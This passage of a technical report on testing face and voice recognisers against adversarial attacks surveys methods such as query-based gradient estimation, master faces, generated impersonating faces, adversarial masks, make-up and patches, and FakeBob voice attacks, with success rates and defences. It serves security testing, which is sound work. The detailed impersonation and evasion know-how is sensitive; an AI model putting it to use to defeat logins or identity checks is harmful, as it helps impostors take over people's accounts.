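| MTCNN | 100% | 66% | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 100% | 97% | 92% | 92% |
| Dlib | 53% | 23% | 100% | 83% | 48% |
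| MediaPipe | 57% | 22% | 99% | 85% | 54% |
| CenterFace | 58% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 53% |

In the worst case, using a different face detector cut the attack success rate from 100% to 22%. Attacks computed with OpenCV's crops worked at least 90% of the time against every detector, but most attacks computed with other crops did badly against OpenCV. Detectors with similar crops, such as MTCNN and RetinaFace, were almost interchangeable. In a check on attacks made with CenterFace, however, the overlap between crops explained only about 15% of the variation in success.

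An operator should not treat an unusual detector as a defence. At the lower false match rate of a real system, more of these attacks would succeed. The study also gives no rejection rates for unaltered pictures, so some of the successes may be ordinary false non-matches.

Changing the recogniser's resizing method made almost no difference. MIM computed through nearest-neighbour resizing was the only unusual case, as it barely altered the embedding whichever method the recogniser used.

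Croft and colleagues then varied the preprocessing during the attack. At each step they averaged the objective over nine versions of the picture, five cropped using randomly chosen detectors and four randomly resized. They report an improvement of up to 27% in the abstract, but the largest gain in the results table is 24 points, for LowKey against OpenCV, from 66% to 90%. Success against the attacker's original detector did not fall. However, the random detectors came from the same software library as those in the test, so the gain against a detector new to the attacker may be smaller.

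A test, even a white-box one, overstates an attack if it crops the altered picture with the face box found in the original instead of detecting the face again. The researchers reused the original box in their main experiment. When they ran MTCNN on the altered pictures, the box shifted slightly, and the average cosine similarity between the original and LowKey's version rose from −0.58 to −0.30.

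### Attacks that query the recogniser

With similarity scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient without a surrogate. The obvious method changes one input at a time and notes how the score moves. For a picture of 112 by 112 pixels in colour, that takes 37,633 queries for a single gradient. *Natural evolution strategies* (NES) need far fewer. The attacker draws n random patterns u₁ to uₙ, adds and subtracts each in a small amount σ, and weights the patterns by the change in score:

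g ≈ (1 / 2σn) · Σ [s(x + σuᵢ) − s(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Here s(x) is the score the service returns for picture x. The estimate gives only a rough direction, but that is enough for taking many small steps.

A yes-or-no answer carries much less information than a similarity score. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the answer changes only at the decision boundary, so the search has to stay close to it. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) built an evolutionary attack for this case in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), a survey, gives the attack's objective as minimising ‖x′ − x‖₂ + P(x′), where x is the original image, x′ is the altered image, and the penalty P is zero if the recogniser makes the wanted mistake and infinite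 otherwise.

For impersonation, the attacker can start from a photograph of the victim, which the recogniser accepts, and gradually change it towards their own picture. Each round adds random noise biased towards that picture. The attacker keeps the result only if the recogniser still accepts it and it is closer to their own picture. Dong and colleagues made the search faster by searching fewer dimensions and learning from past rounds which directions tend to succeed. They fooled several recognisers of the time and one commercial system. Attackers can also save queries by using a surrogate's gradients to find promising directions.

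Both kinds of search are *adaptive*, meaning each query depends on the results of earlier ones. An operator can notice thousands of nearly identical pictures, and detectors exist for such patterns. A tester should therefore report the number of queries along with the success rate.

### A matching face from one batch of 100 comparisons

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no adaptive queries. The attack generates a new face instead of slightly altering an existing picture. This face looks like a different person, for instance one of another sex, but the recogniser matches it to the target.

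Embeddings of d numbers, scaled to length 1, lie on a sphere. Kim and colleagues found that faces with a shared attribute, such as being male, fill much of a smaller sphere, the part of the large one that lies in a subspace of k dimensions. For a randomly placed target embedding, the expected squared cosine between it and the closest point on the smaller sphere is k/d, so the cosine is typically about √(k/d). With k = 100 and d = 512, that is 0.44, and many recognisers accept a pair at 0.34. A male face that matches a given woman's photograph should therefore exist for an attacker to find.

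To do so, the attacker prepares k faces that span the smaller sphere and asks the service to compare the target's photograph with each of them. Let s be the list of cosines it returns, and let R be the matrix of cosines between the prepared faces. The closest point is then a weighted sum of the prepared faces' embeddings, with weights R⁻¹s. The attacker cannot see the service's embeddings, but can apply the same weights to their own model's embeddings of the prepared faces. A template inversion network then turns the result into a picture.

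This works only if the same mixture of faces gives the same identity in both models. Kim and colleagues tested this with 10,000 random mixtures, and a third recogniser accepted almost all of the resulting pairs as matches. The commercial service returned confidence scores instead of cosines, so the researchers used a fitted curve to convert them to cosines.

The attack needs 100 comparisons per target, all fixed in advance and sent as one batch. Building the table R takes a few thousand more, but the attacker builds it once and reuses it. In the best of the main tests, 93.87% of the generated faces matched the target at the service's default confidence threshold of 0.8 and had the intended attribute. At 0.99, the setting the provider recommends for law enforcement, the rate fell to 13.70%. In a further test on CelebA-HQ, it reached 41.0% at 0.99. Transfer without any queries succeeded in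 only 0.01% of cases on the photographs used in the 93.87% test, but in up to 48% on an easier set.

The attacker needs a photograph of the target, who may be the attacker. Researchers generated profile pictures that did not look like them, registered these on dating platforms and passed the live face check with their own faces. The platforms then marked the invented person as verified.

Since the cosine has to reach the threshold τ, the attacker needs at least k = dτ² prepared faces. For d = 512, that is 60 faces at a threshold of 0.34 and 251 at 0.7. Raising the threshold of an existing recogniser would reject too many genuine users, but a prototype that Kim and colleagues trained from scratch for a higher threshold cut the attack's success rate by more than 80%.

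### A few attempts at a login

The attacker with the least access has no photograph of the victim, no scores and only a few attempts. The usual baseline is a stranger who tries a different ordinary face each time. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the probability that at least one of thirty attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)³⁰, or about 0.3%.

A *master face* is a picture meant to beat this baseline by matching many people at once. Researchers had already tried this with fingerprints. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, searched the internal codes of a face generator for master faces. They reported that, on three recognisers, fewer than ten of them matched over 40% of the people in LFW, a standard set of photographs. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) extended the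 work to newer recognisers, a more diverse set of faces and three-dimensional face recognition.

*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) objected that the earlier work had used older recognisers and had hardly tested its master faces on other people or other models. In the paper's own experiments, master faces did not carry over well to either. It also argued on theoretical grounds that a recogniser that separates identities perfectly can tell apart several orders of magnitude more people than any one face can match, so a master face covers a negligible share of them.

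The experiments were convincing, but the theoretical argument is incomplete because real recognisers do not separate people perfectly. Embeddings cluster, and a face placed in a dense region matches more people than an average face does. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a coverage problem. Each candidate embedding z is surrounded by a region of embeddings similar enough to match it. An attacker with Q attempts wants the Q regions that together contain the most people. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the region that covers the most people not yet covered, is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage from a given list of candidates.

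The attacker also needs to know where the target's embeddings cluster. Paik and colleagues assume that the login runs on a commercial comparison service and that the attacker buys access to the same service. Let the columns of A be the service's embeddings of the attacker's own collection of faces. The attacker cannot see A, but the pairwise scores give S = AᵀA. Any matrix L with LᵀL = S equals A up to a rotation or reflection, which leaves the distances between embeddings unchanged. The attacker can therefore solve the coverage problem on L and then use further scores to reconstruct faces for the chosen points. The fees for the commercial service in the study came to about $100. Limits on login attempts do not stop these queries, because the attacker sends none of them to the login under attack.

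The table gives the share of 10,572 people whom at least one of 30 faces matched.

| FMR | Open model, ordinary faces | Open model, master faces | Commercial service, ordinary faces | Commercial service, master faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.042% | 12.52% | 3.290% | 7.441% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.331% | 2.197% | 0.332% | 1.039% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.062% | 0.285% | 0.045% | 0.153% |

The study's headline figure is an improvement of up to 9.5 times within 30 attempts. That figure comes from a test with five attempts on the open model, at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, where master faces matched 0.076% of the LFW photographs and ordinary faces matched 0.008%. The steps between the published rates suggest that 0.076% is only about six photographs. The same test on the larger set gave an improvement of 4 times. An improvement of three to seven times, as in the middle row of the table, is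 better supported. Even this may be slightly too high, because Paik and colleagues chose two of the search settings based on the results they produced. They also submitted image files directly and did not test the attack through a camera.

A success rate of 1% poses little threat to any one account, but it matters when an attacker can try many. Thirty attempts on each of 1,000 accounts would open about ten accounts with master faces and about three with ordinary ones. The risk is greater for a door that opens to anyone enrolled. At the commercial service's rates for an FMR of 1 in 10,000, 30 master faces have a 65% chance of matching at least one of 100 enrolled people, compared with 28% for 30 ordinary faces. An operator who calculates the limit on attempts from the FMR alone should therefore set it several times lower.

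### People who alter their own photographs

Some people use adversarial examples to protect themselves. In *image cloaking*, they alter their photographs before posting them, so that a company collecting pictures from the web cannot use them to recognise the person who posted them. *FoggySight* (2020), an early scheme, targets facial search services whose operators have no interest in people's privacy. It leaves the faces recognisable to humans.

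The best-known tools are Fawkes and LowKey. In Croft and colleagues' version for a single model, LowKey maximises

[‖f(A(x)) − f(A(x′))‖² + ‖f(A(x)) − f(A(G(x′)))‖²] / ‖f(A(x))‖ − γ · LPIPS(x, x′)

where A crops, aligns and resizes the face, G blurs the picture, and LPIPS measures how different two pictures look to people, with weight γ. The blurred copy is there to make the protection survive processing, and the original tool also uses several surrogates.

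Newer tools hide the alteration in a visible edit. Wang and colleagues designed *Flux-Guard* for people who already want to retouch a portrait, for instance by adding glasses or lipstick. It steers the edited face towards another identity. It kept the highest success rate among the compared tools after JPEG compression, blurring and attempted cleaning with a diffusion model. However, its rate of 86.5% counts matches with the other identity, and a picture that matches that identity may still match its owner. In database searches, which are closer to the real threat, the other identity came first in 58.5% of searches on average and in 26.3% with FaceNet.

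*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) raises an objection that no such test can answer. A person alters a photograph once, before publishing it, and the alteration has to fool every later model, including models trained on altered photographs and models built with methods not yet invented. The company can keep the photographs and wait for a better model. The paper demonstrates this against Fawkes, which people had downloaded more than 500,000 times, and against LowKey. Later improvements to these tools can't protect photographs that a company has already copied, because nobody can recall them.

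The protection can also weaken without any effort by the company, as when LowKey's fell to 22% with a different face detector. Cloaking may still delay recognition by today's systems, but it cannot guarantee lasting anonymity. The same weakness helps the operator of a watch list that contains cloaked pictures, who can compute new templates with a later model if the original image files are still available.

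## Testing against attacks worn or shown to the camera

A person walking past a street camera can change only what the camera records, for example by wearing patterned glasses or make-up, or by holding up a phone. Tests that alter image files directly are a poor guide to such attacks, because a worn pattern has to survive printing, distance, head movements and changing light. In one measurement, printing a pattern and scanning it back changed its pixels by 22.9 brightness steps on average. The white-box dodging attacks described earlier needed a median change of less than 2 steps, and the printer's errors would hide a change that small.

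### Optimising a pattern for many views

An attacker who has to wear the change therefore gives up faint changes across the whole picture and uses strong colours in a small area. Let A(x, p) be the photograph x with the pattern p placed on the face. A pattern computed for one photograph usually fails on the next, so the attacker optimises it for many views at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this method as *expectation over transformation*. For dodging, it becomes:

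minimise E[ s(f(t(A(x, p))), f(r)) ]

Here E is the average over random transformations t and, usually, over several photographs x. Each t might rotate, shift, rescale or brighten the picture, or add camera noise. At every step the attacker draws new transformations, computes the gradient through each and averages the results. For impersonation, the attacker maximises the same average, with r showing the victim.

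Athalye and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier, not a face recogniser. They 3D-printed a turtle with an optimised surface pattern, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints. It labelled a printed baseball with such a pattern an espresso in 59 of 100. When the same objects were printed without the pattern, it labelled them correctly every time. A pattern that must work under a wider range of transformations generally has to change the surface more, so a gate where people stand still at a fixed distance may be vulnerable to subtler patterns than a corridor. The tester should choose transformations that suit the site.

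Distance also destroys fine detail. Suppose a pattern has black and white stripes one pixel wide, with values 0 and 255. From twice as far away, the camera merges each pair of stripes into a uniform grey of 127.5, while stripes eight pixels wide remain visible at four. Attackers therefore add a penalty called *total variation*, which is low when neighbouring pixels are alike:

TV(p) = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

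A second penalty, the *non-printability score*, keeps the pattern to colours that the printer can produce. If C is the set of those colours, the score of one pixel is the product of its distances to all of them:

NPS(pᵢ,ⱼ) = ∏ |pᵢ,ⱼ − c|, over all c in C

The product is zero if the pixel matches any printable colour. The attacker sums each penalty over the pattern, multiplies it by a weight, and adds it to the quantity being minimised. If the weights are too high, the pattern is smooth and printable but no longer fools the recogniser.

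### Glasses, fabric masks and make-up

The survey *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) traces physical attacks on face recognition to the eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues made in 2016. Three of the researchers wore printed frames indoors, at a fixed distance and with neutral expressions. They knew the parameters of both networks they attacked. Dodging succeeded in 80% to 100% of the pictures, depending on the wearer and the network. Impersonation succeeded in 16% to 100%, and two of the six attempts failed completely once the system required a minimum confidence. The networks chose from fixed lists of 10 and 143 people, so these rates do not apply to a modern recogniser that compares embeddings.

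The frames had to be computed for each wearer. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) averaged the objective over photographs of 100 people to get one pattern that anyone could wear on a fabric face mask. They used a 3D face model to simulate how the mask would sit on each face. Thirty participants then walked along a corridor towards a camera, once with each mask. The system used an ArcFace model known to the attackers and a threshold with an FMR of 1%. It recognised people in 74.83% of video frames without a mask, 53.04% with an ordinary blue mask and 5.72% with the adversarial one.

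To avoid false alarms, the system reported a person only after recognising them in seven of ten consecutive frames. Under this rule, the adversarial fabric mask hid 29 of the 30 participants, while no control mask hid more than five. The researchers also tried a defence that digitally covers the worn mask with a blue one before recognition. This raised the recognition rate from 5.72% of frames to 57.3%, about the same as for a real blue mask.

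In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues tried to evade face recognition with make-up, using only everyday colours and techniques. Their software found the regions of the face that most affected recognition by FaceNet, the surrogate, and they added digital make-up there until FaceNet no longer recognised the person. A make-up artist copied the result onto the faces of 20 participants, who walked past two corridor cameras connected to an ArcFace recogniser. It recognised them in 1.22% of frames, compared with 47.57% without make-up and 33.73% with random make-up of similar strength. The attack clearly worked, but the failure rate of almost 99% overstates its effect, because the system also failed to recognise the participants in more than half of frames without make-up.

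### Three recent trials

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, built a grey, symmetrical patch for the forehead without using gradients. Their search starts from a blank patch. In each round it tries 32 random blurred spots and adds the one that most reduces ArcFace's similarity score. The search takes about 10,000 queries, according to the abstract. Other people can wear the finished patch, and the attacker does not need to query the target system again.

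Ten people wearing the patch walked towards a camera for 60 seconds, indoors and in daylight, moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. The researchers searched for each face in two photograph collections to which they had added ten pictures of each participant. The table gives the share of frames that the recogniser misidentified.

| Collection and light | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| LFW, indoors | 63.4% | 92.0% |
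| LFW, outdoors | 65.5% | 96.0% |
| CelebA, indoors | 66.6% | 99.1% |
| CelebA, outdoors | 71.6% | 99.4% |

FaceNet did worse even though the patch was designed on ArcFace. Much of the effect on FaceNet may come from hiding the forehead, while the effect on ArcFace may come mostly from the pattern. In tests on image files, pasting a stranger's forehead over the real one defeated FaceNet in 68.2% of LFW pairs and ArcFace in only 5.7%. The optimised patch defeated them in 86.4% and 80.7%. The trial with real people had no such control and no bare-faced run. The paper also contradicts itself about the trial's conditions, because its limitations section describes the trial as indoor and lists outdoor light as still to be tested.

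In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled trial with a less dramatic result. They optimised only the colours, width and angle of stripes and chevrons, so that anyone could paint the patterns on a face in five to ten minutes. They photographed twenty participants in five positions and at two distances, with a bare face, a random pattern and two optimised patterns. They then tested ten recognisers on the 1,120 photographs, using thresholds set on the unpainted pictures.

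On average, the recognisers matched 99.5% of pairs without paint, 94.9% with the random pattern and 80.2% with the best optimised one. In an earlier simulation, which used an image generator to add the same pattern to photographs, the average was 26.2%. A tester who relied on the simulation would have greatly overestimated the attack. The simulation still ranked the patterns correctly, so it is useful for choosing which ones to paint. Recognisers also differed widely. One version of FaceNet matched 48.7% of the painted pairs, while IResNet18, the smallest of three related networks, matched 97.2%.

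Several participants said that their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use stricter thresholds, which would make dodging easier. The study's photographs were also sharp and evenly lit, so the paint might work better against poor surveillance images.

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) showed patterns on a phone screen held near the mouth instead of printing them. They computed patterns for each person on three surrogate models and tested them on a commercial recognition camera whose model they did not know. Five volunteers tried five patterns each, five times per pattern, for a total of 125 attempts per method. The best version stopped the camera from identifying the volunteer in 56% of attempts. Three earlier attacks, shown on the same screen, succeeded in 24% to 28%.

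According to the abstract, using a phone screen removes the need for the smoothness penalty. In the results, however, the attack succeeded about 70 times (56%) with the penalty and about 60 times (48%) without it. With only five people, that difference could be chance, but it gives no reason to drop the penalty. The researchers remark that a blank screen or a random pattern did not have the same effect, but they give no rate.

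### Three-dimensional masks and projected light

All the attacks above aim at dodging, except for some of the eyeglass trials. Impersonation is harder because the altered face's embedding has to be close to a specific person's from every angle. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes masks that cover part of the face and change its shape as well as its colour. Moving thousands of surface points separately tends to produce jagged masks that transfer less well to other recognisers. The researchers instead adjusted 224 coefficients of a statistical face model that describe identity, expression and texture, which kept the surface face-like.

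In tests on image files, a mask over the eyes and nose, computed using the ArcFace model, fooled a commercial recognition service in 87.0% of 400 pairs. A flat pattern optimised over transformations fooled it in 36.25%. Wei and colleagues then printed masks for 50 attacker-victim pairs and stuck them to volunteers' faces. They report that the masks got past four commercial services for detecting fake faces, two phones and two access control systems.

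The optimisation worked far better when it started from the victim's own face shape and texture than from random noise. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, success against ArcFace rose from 48.25% to 86.25%. Because such a mask partly copies the victim's features, a tester should also print the victim's eyes and nose without any optimisation, to find out how much the adversarial part adds.

Projected light can be used to attack face recognition without leaving anything on the face. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) reports a feasibility study with 50 subjects, a webcam and an ordinary projector. The study covered dodging and impersonation, and found two open-source recognisers and a commercial one vulnerable. Newer versions of the attack model how skin reflects the light and how the camera processes it, but they still need controlled lighting and a projector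 aimed at the face.

Infrared light is less conspicuous because cameras can record it but people cannot see it. *Invisible Mask* (2018) reports a success rate of over 70%, but this is the share of searches in a photograph collection that found a pattern infrared light could produce. It does not measure how often the attack works for people standing in front of a camera.

### Why the success rates are hard to compare

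The table below shows how often the recogniser failed to identify the wearer in five of the trials.

| Attack | People | Counted per | With the attack | With a random pattern | Bare-faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric mask, Zolfi and colleagues | 30 | Video frame | 94.3% | 45.2% | 25.2% |
| Make-up, Guetta and colleagues | 20 | Video frame | 98.8% | 66.3% | 52.4% |
| Forehead patch on ArcFace, Kaznacheev and colleagues | 10 | Video frame | 63.4–71.6% | No figure | No figure |
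| Face paint, ten recognisers, Borsukiewicz and colleagues | 20 | Pair of photographs | 19.8% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Phone screen, Leonenkova and colleagues | 5 | Attempt | 56% | No figure | No figure |

The rates in the "With the attack" column do not give a reliable ranking of the attacks, because the trials used different cameras, distances and thresholds. These differences are reflected in the bare-faced rates, which range from 0.5% to 52.4%. The fabric mask's pattern hid 29 of 30 people in its own trial, but it succeeded in 28% of attempts when Leonenkova and colleagues showed it on a phone as one of three earlier attacks. The surface, camera and recogniser were all different in the phone test.

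Frames are a poor unit for counting successes because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Suppose ten people each appear in 1,800 frames, which is one minute of video at 30 frames per second. If the correlation between frames of the same person is ρ, the 18,000 frames carry as much information about the average success rate as 18,000 / (1 + 1,799ρ) independent frames. At ρ = 0.5, that is about 20. A margin of error that treated all the frames as independent would therefore be far too narrow. Counting people instead still leaves much uncertainty, since 29 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true rate as low as 83%.

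A system may still identify a person even when it fails to recognise them in most frames. In the fabric mask trial, the recogniser failed in about 70% of frames when participants wore masks printed with an ordinary male or female lower face. The system still reported at least 25 of the 30 participants, because it needed only one run of good frames. The test should count the decisions the real system would make, such as raising an alarm at a watch-list camera or accepting a login.

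In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) developed a protocol that tests every pattern under the same conditions. They mounted a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The screen showed each pattern in the same place, so they could compare patterns without reprinting them or asking anyone to repeat a pose. They varied the distance from 2 to 9 metres and the horizontal angle from −45 to +45 degrees, and included a blank screen and random noise as controls. The patterns tended to weaken with distance, but erratically, so a test at one or two distances could easily miss a distance at which an attack works well.

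Their targets were systems that detect people, not ones that recognise faces. A cardboard face is also flat, so a login with a depth sensor should reject it whatever its pattern. For face recognition, the protocol is best used to choose the strongest patterns, which volunteers then wear. Each volunteer should also be tested with a bare face, with a blank version of the accessory, and with a random pattern, at the same marked positions and under the same lamps. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) applies a similar rule by photographing clean and attacked pictures from the same laptop display with the same camera, so that screen artefacts cannot explain the difference. According to Wei and colleagues, no common benchmark yet covers video from several angles, depth and infrared sensors, and changing light.

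### Detecting attacks at the sensor

*Presentation attack detection* checks whether a genuine, unaltered face is in front of the camera. Software can search an ordinary camera image for paper edges, screen patterns or unnatural reflections. A depth sensor can detect whether the face is flat, and an infrared camera can check whether it reflects light as skin does. Some systems also ask the user to turn their head or respond to changing colours on the screen.

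ISO/IEC 30107-3, the part of the presentation attack standard that covers testing, defines two main error rates:

- The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that the detector classifies as genuine.
- The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector classifies as attacks.

A stricter detector accepts fewer attacks (a lower APCER) but rejects more genuine users (a higher BPCER), so neither rate means much alone. At a BPCER of 5%, a bank with 10,000 genuine logins a day would reject 500 of them. Testers calculate the APCER separately for each type of attack, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a detector stops all of 150 paper prints but accepts 30 of 50 masks. The error rate across all 200 attacks is 15%, but the APCER for masks is 60%.

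A third rate, the *impostor attack presentation accept rate* (IAPAR), covers the detector and the recogniser together, and is the one that matters to a bank. If the detector passes 60% of masks and the recogniser matches 40% of those, the IAPAR for masks is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%.

In an independent test in 2023, NIST found that none of 82 software detectors using ordinary pictures or video caught every type of attack. The *Ghost Attack* samples evaded presentation attack detection and face matching at the same time. The three-dimensional printed masks were built to defeat depth and infrared checks as well. They resemble a real face in both kinds of image, whereas flat patterns stand out.

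A detector's success against the other worn attacks depends on what it checks. Glasses, make-up and face paint leave most of a living, moving face visible, so a test for flatness or movement may pass them. A detector trained on make-up or partial masks is more likely to catch them, but may also reject people who wear them innocently. Projected visible light should barely change an infrared image, so comparing infrared and visible images might expose it. Each of these expectations needs testing, because the trials above mostly measured recognition without a detector. An attacker can also add the detector's score to the objective and optimise against the recognition and detection networks together, so a thorough tester should do the same.

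A shirt printed with an ordinary face can be used to attack face recognition, without an adversarial pattern. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022) tested such shirts and found that several face detectors almost always detected the printed face. In some scenarios, the wearer could also hide their real face. A camera that processes every face it finds needs a check for printed faces.

Detection also helps less against dodging than against impersonation. A login system can refuse anyone whose face looks altered, so the attacker gains nothing. A watch-list camera in a station can only raise an alert, so its operator needs staff to respond, and the BPCER determines how many innocent people they stop.

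*Injection attack detection* checks how the picture reached the system. The app can look for virtual camera software and signs of a modified phone, or a trusted camera can sign each picture cryptographically so that the server can verify its origin. The server can also ask for a random response that a prepared video would not contain. If the attacker has to send the altered image files of the previous two sections through a fake camera, these checks could stop them regardless of the perturbation. Presentation attack detection may pass the same files, because an injected picture of a real face has no paper edge or screen pattern. Injection attack detection is not designed to catch someone who wears adversarial glasses in front of a genuine camera, because the picture reaches the system in the normal way.

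The APCER and BPCER can be calculated for injection attacks in the same way, with each injection method treated as a separate attack type. These checks are much less useful to a service that accepts uploaded photographs, because its users normally submit images as files. The researchers who studied electromagnetic interference with the camera place it outside the standard's definition of a presentation attack. A search for virtual cameras would not find it either, because the pictures come from the real camera.

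## Testing voice, fingerprint and iris recognisers

The routine for testing a face recogniser also works for other traits, but the signal is different, and so is the kind of alteration that somebody might notice.

| Trait | What the sensor records | What the system compares | What could give an alteration away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | A picture | Embeddings | A visible pattern |
| Voice | Thousands of sound pressure readings a second | Embeddings | Audible noise |
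| Fingerprint | A picture of the ridges, often of only part of the finger | Usually minutiae | Little, as people rarely look at the picture |
| Iris | A close-up of the eye | Iris codes | A visible change in the texture |

After face recognition, voice recognition has the most evidence, including attacks on current models and trials using real loudspeakers. The fingerprint and iris experiments below are from 2017 and 2019, and the researchers tested their attacks only as image files.

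### Small changes to a recording

Three seconds of speech, recorded at the usual 16,000 samples a second, is 48,000 numbers. Most speaker recognisers first measure the energy in a few dozen frequency bands, many times a second, and a network turns these measurements into an embedding. An attacker who knows the parameters can compute a gradient through all these steps and run PGD on the samples, just as on pixels, with ε limiting the change to each sample.

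Testers report the size of the change as a *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the change)

At 30 dB the speech has 1,000 times the power of the change. This is an average over the clip, so noise that nobody hears under a loud vowel may be audible in a pause. Pauses can also help an attacker, because some detectors of fake speech rely on silence and background noise. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes an attack that alters only these.

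Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, attacked four current speaker recognisers with PGD and MIM. Without an attack, the *equal error rate* (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the FMR and the FNMR are equal, was between 0.20% and 1.25%. After 200 attack steps, with an average SNR above 30 dB, it was around 80% in most cases, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

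The number of steps mattered as much as it does for faces. On ECAPA-TDNN, one of the four recognisers, MIM raised the EER to 26.7% after 10 steps, 69.4% after 50 and 81.2% after 200. The EER is still a poor measure for a security test, because calculating it means setting a new threshold to suit the attacked clips, which an operator cannot do.

### When the attacker sees only scores or decisions

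The best-known attack of this kind on voices is FakeBob, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, built for systems that return a similarity score. For a login, the attacker minimises

max(θ − S(x), −κ)

where S(x) is the score of clip x against the victim's reference, θ is the threshold and κ is a safety margin. FakeBob estimates the gradient with natural evolution strategies, using 50 queries per step, and keeps every sample within ε of the original.

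The attacker also has to find the acceptance threshold θ, which the service may not disclose. FakeBob sets a target slightly above the clip's current score, alters the clip until its score reaches the target, then raises the target and repeats. The first accepted clip scores just above θ, and FakeBob uses that score as its estimate. On one system with thresholds between 1.45 and 1.84, the estimates were at most 0.03 too high.

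FakeBob succeeded in 99% of attempts on two older types of open-source recogniser. At the login thresholds used, these recognisers accepted more than one impostor in ten even without an attack, so the result is weak evidence of how FakeBob would perform against a strict login. Talentedsoft, a commercial service with an FMR of 0.15%, was a better test. FakeBob succeeded against it every time, with about 2,500 queries on average. When Bai and colleagues ran FakeBob against ECAPA-TDNN in 2026, it still succeeded in 76.6% of attempts, at an average SNR of 25 dB.

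The search is much harder without scores, as it is for faces. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) explains that the clips an attacker wants occupy only a very small region of all possible clips. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023) notes that such a search can take more than 10,000 queries. Playing 10,000 five-second clips to a microphone would take about 14 hours.

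An attacker can avoid these queries by using surrogates. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, ran PGD on four speaker recognisers and tried each clip on the others. With one surrogate, between 11.2% and 78.2% of the impersonations succeeded, depending on the pair of surrogate and target. With three surrogates, the range was 66.7% to 88.9%. The advice to use several dissimilar surrogates therefore holds for voices too.

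Chen and colleagues also used a surrogate against Microsoft Azure, which returned decisions but no scores. On its identification service, 26 of 100 clips passed as the intended speaker, at an SNR of only 6.8 dB. On its login service, 190 of 200 clips produced an error message about noise, and one of the other ten passed. They report this as a 10% success rate, but an attacker would have needed about 200 attempts for one success.

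### Why loudspeakers weaken the attack

A clip played through a loudspeaker picks up echoes and background noise, and neither the loudspeaker nor the microphone responds equally to all frequencies. These distortions can easily be larger than the change the attacker made to the clip.

Wang and colleagues measured the loss with three loudspeakers and three phones. They also trained a network, the neural replay simulator, to predict how a clip will sound after playback. With the simulator, PGD starts from a simulated replay of the original recording and stops only when a simulated replay of the altered clip passes.

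| Recogniser attacked | Attack computed on | Sent as a file | Played aloud | Played aloud, with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet | RawNet | 100% | 33.5% | 66.9% |
| RawNet | Three other models | 88.9% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| ECAPA | ECAPA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ECAPA | Three other models | 70.3% | 57.8% | 75.8% |

After playback, the white-box attack on RawNet did worse than the transfer attack. Wang and colleagues attribute this to RawNet learning its features from the raw samples, whereas the other three models use fixed features based on human hearing. Another likely cause is that the attack stopped as soon as the clip passed, which left no margin for distortion. A tester who plays clips aloud should therefore require a score well above the threshold and not assume that the white-box attack is the worst case.

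The phones were 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker in a soundproof studio, so these rates would probably be lower in an ordinary room. Chen and colleagues tried greater distances in a fairly quiet room, after raising FakeBob's limit from 0.002 to 0.05 of the maximum amplitude. Against an older identification system, all the clips worked at up to one metre, 70% at two metres, 40% at four and 10% at eight. At eight metres the system also rejected 32% of genuine speakers. White noise about as loud as the speech cut the success rate at one metre from 100% to 20%.

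Changes this strong are easy to hear. In a listening test, 84.8% of participants noticed noise in clips that still worked after playback, compared with 10.7% for unaltered recordings. The noise would matter in a bank branch, where staff could hear it, but not on an automated telephone line with no one listening.

### New speech instead of an altered recording

*Voice cloning* imitates a person from a recording of their voice. The result is meant to sound like the victim to people as well as to recognisers, so it does not depend on a weakness of one particular recogniser. A test report should list success rates for cloning and for perturbations separately, because they measure different things.

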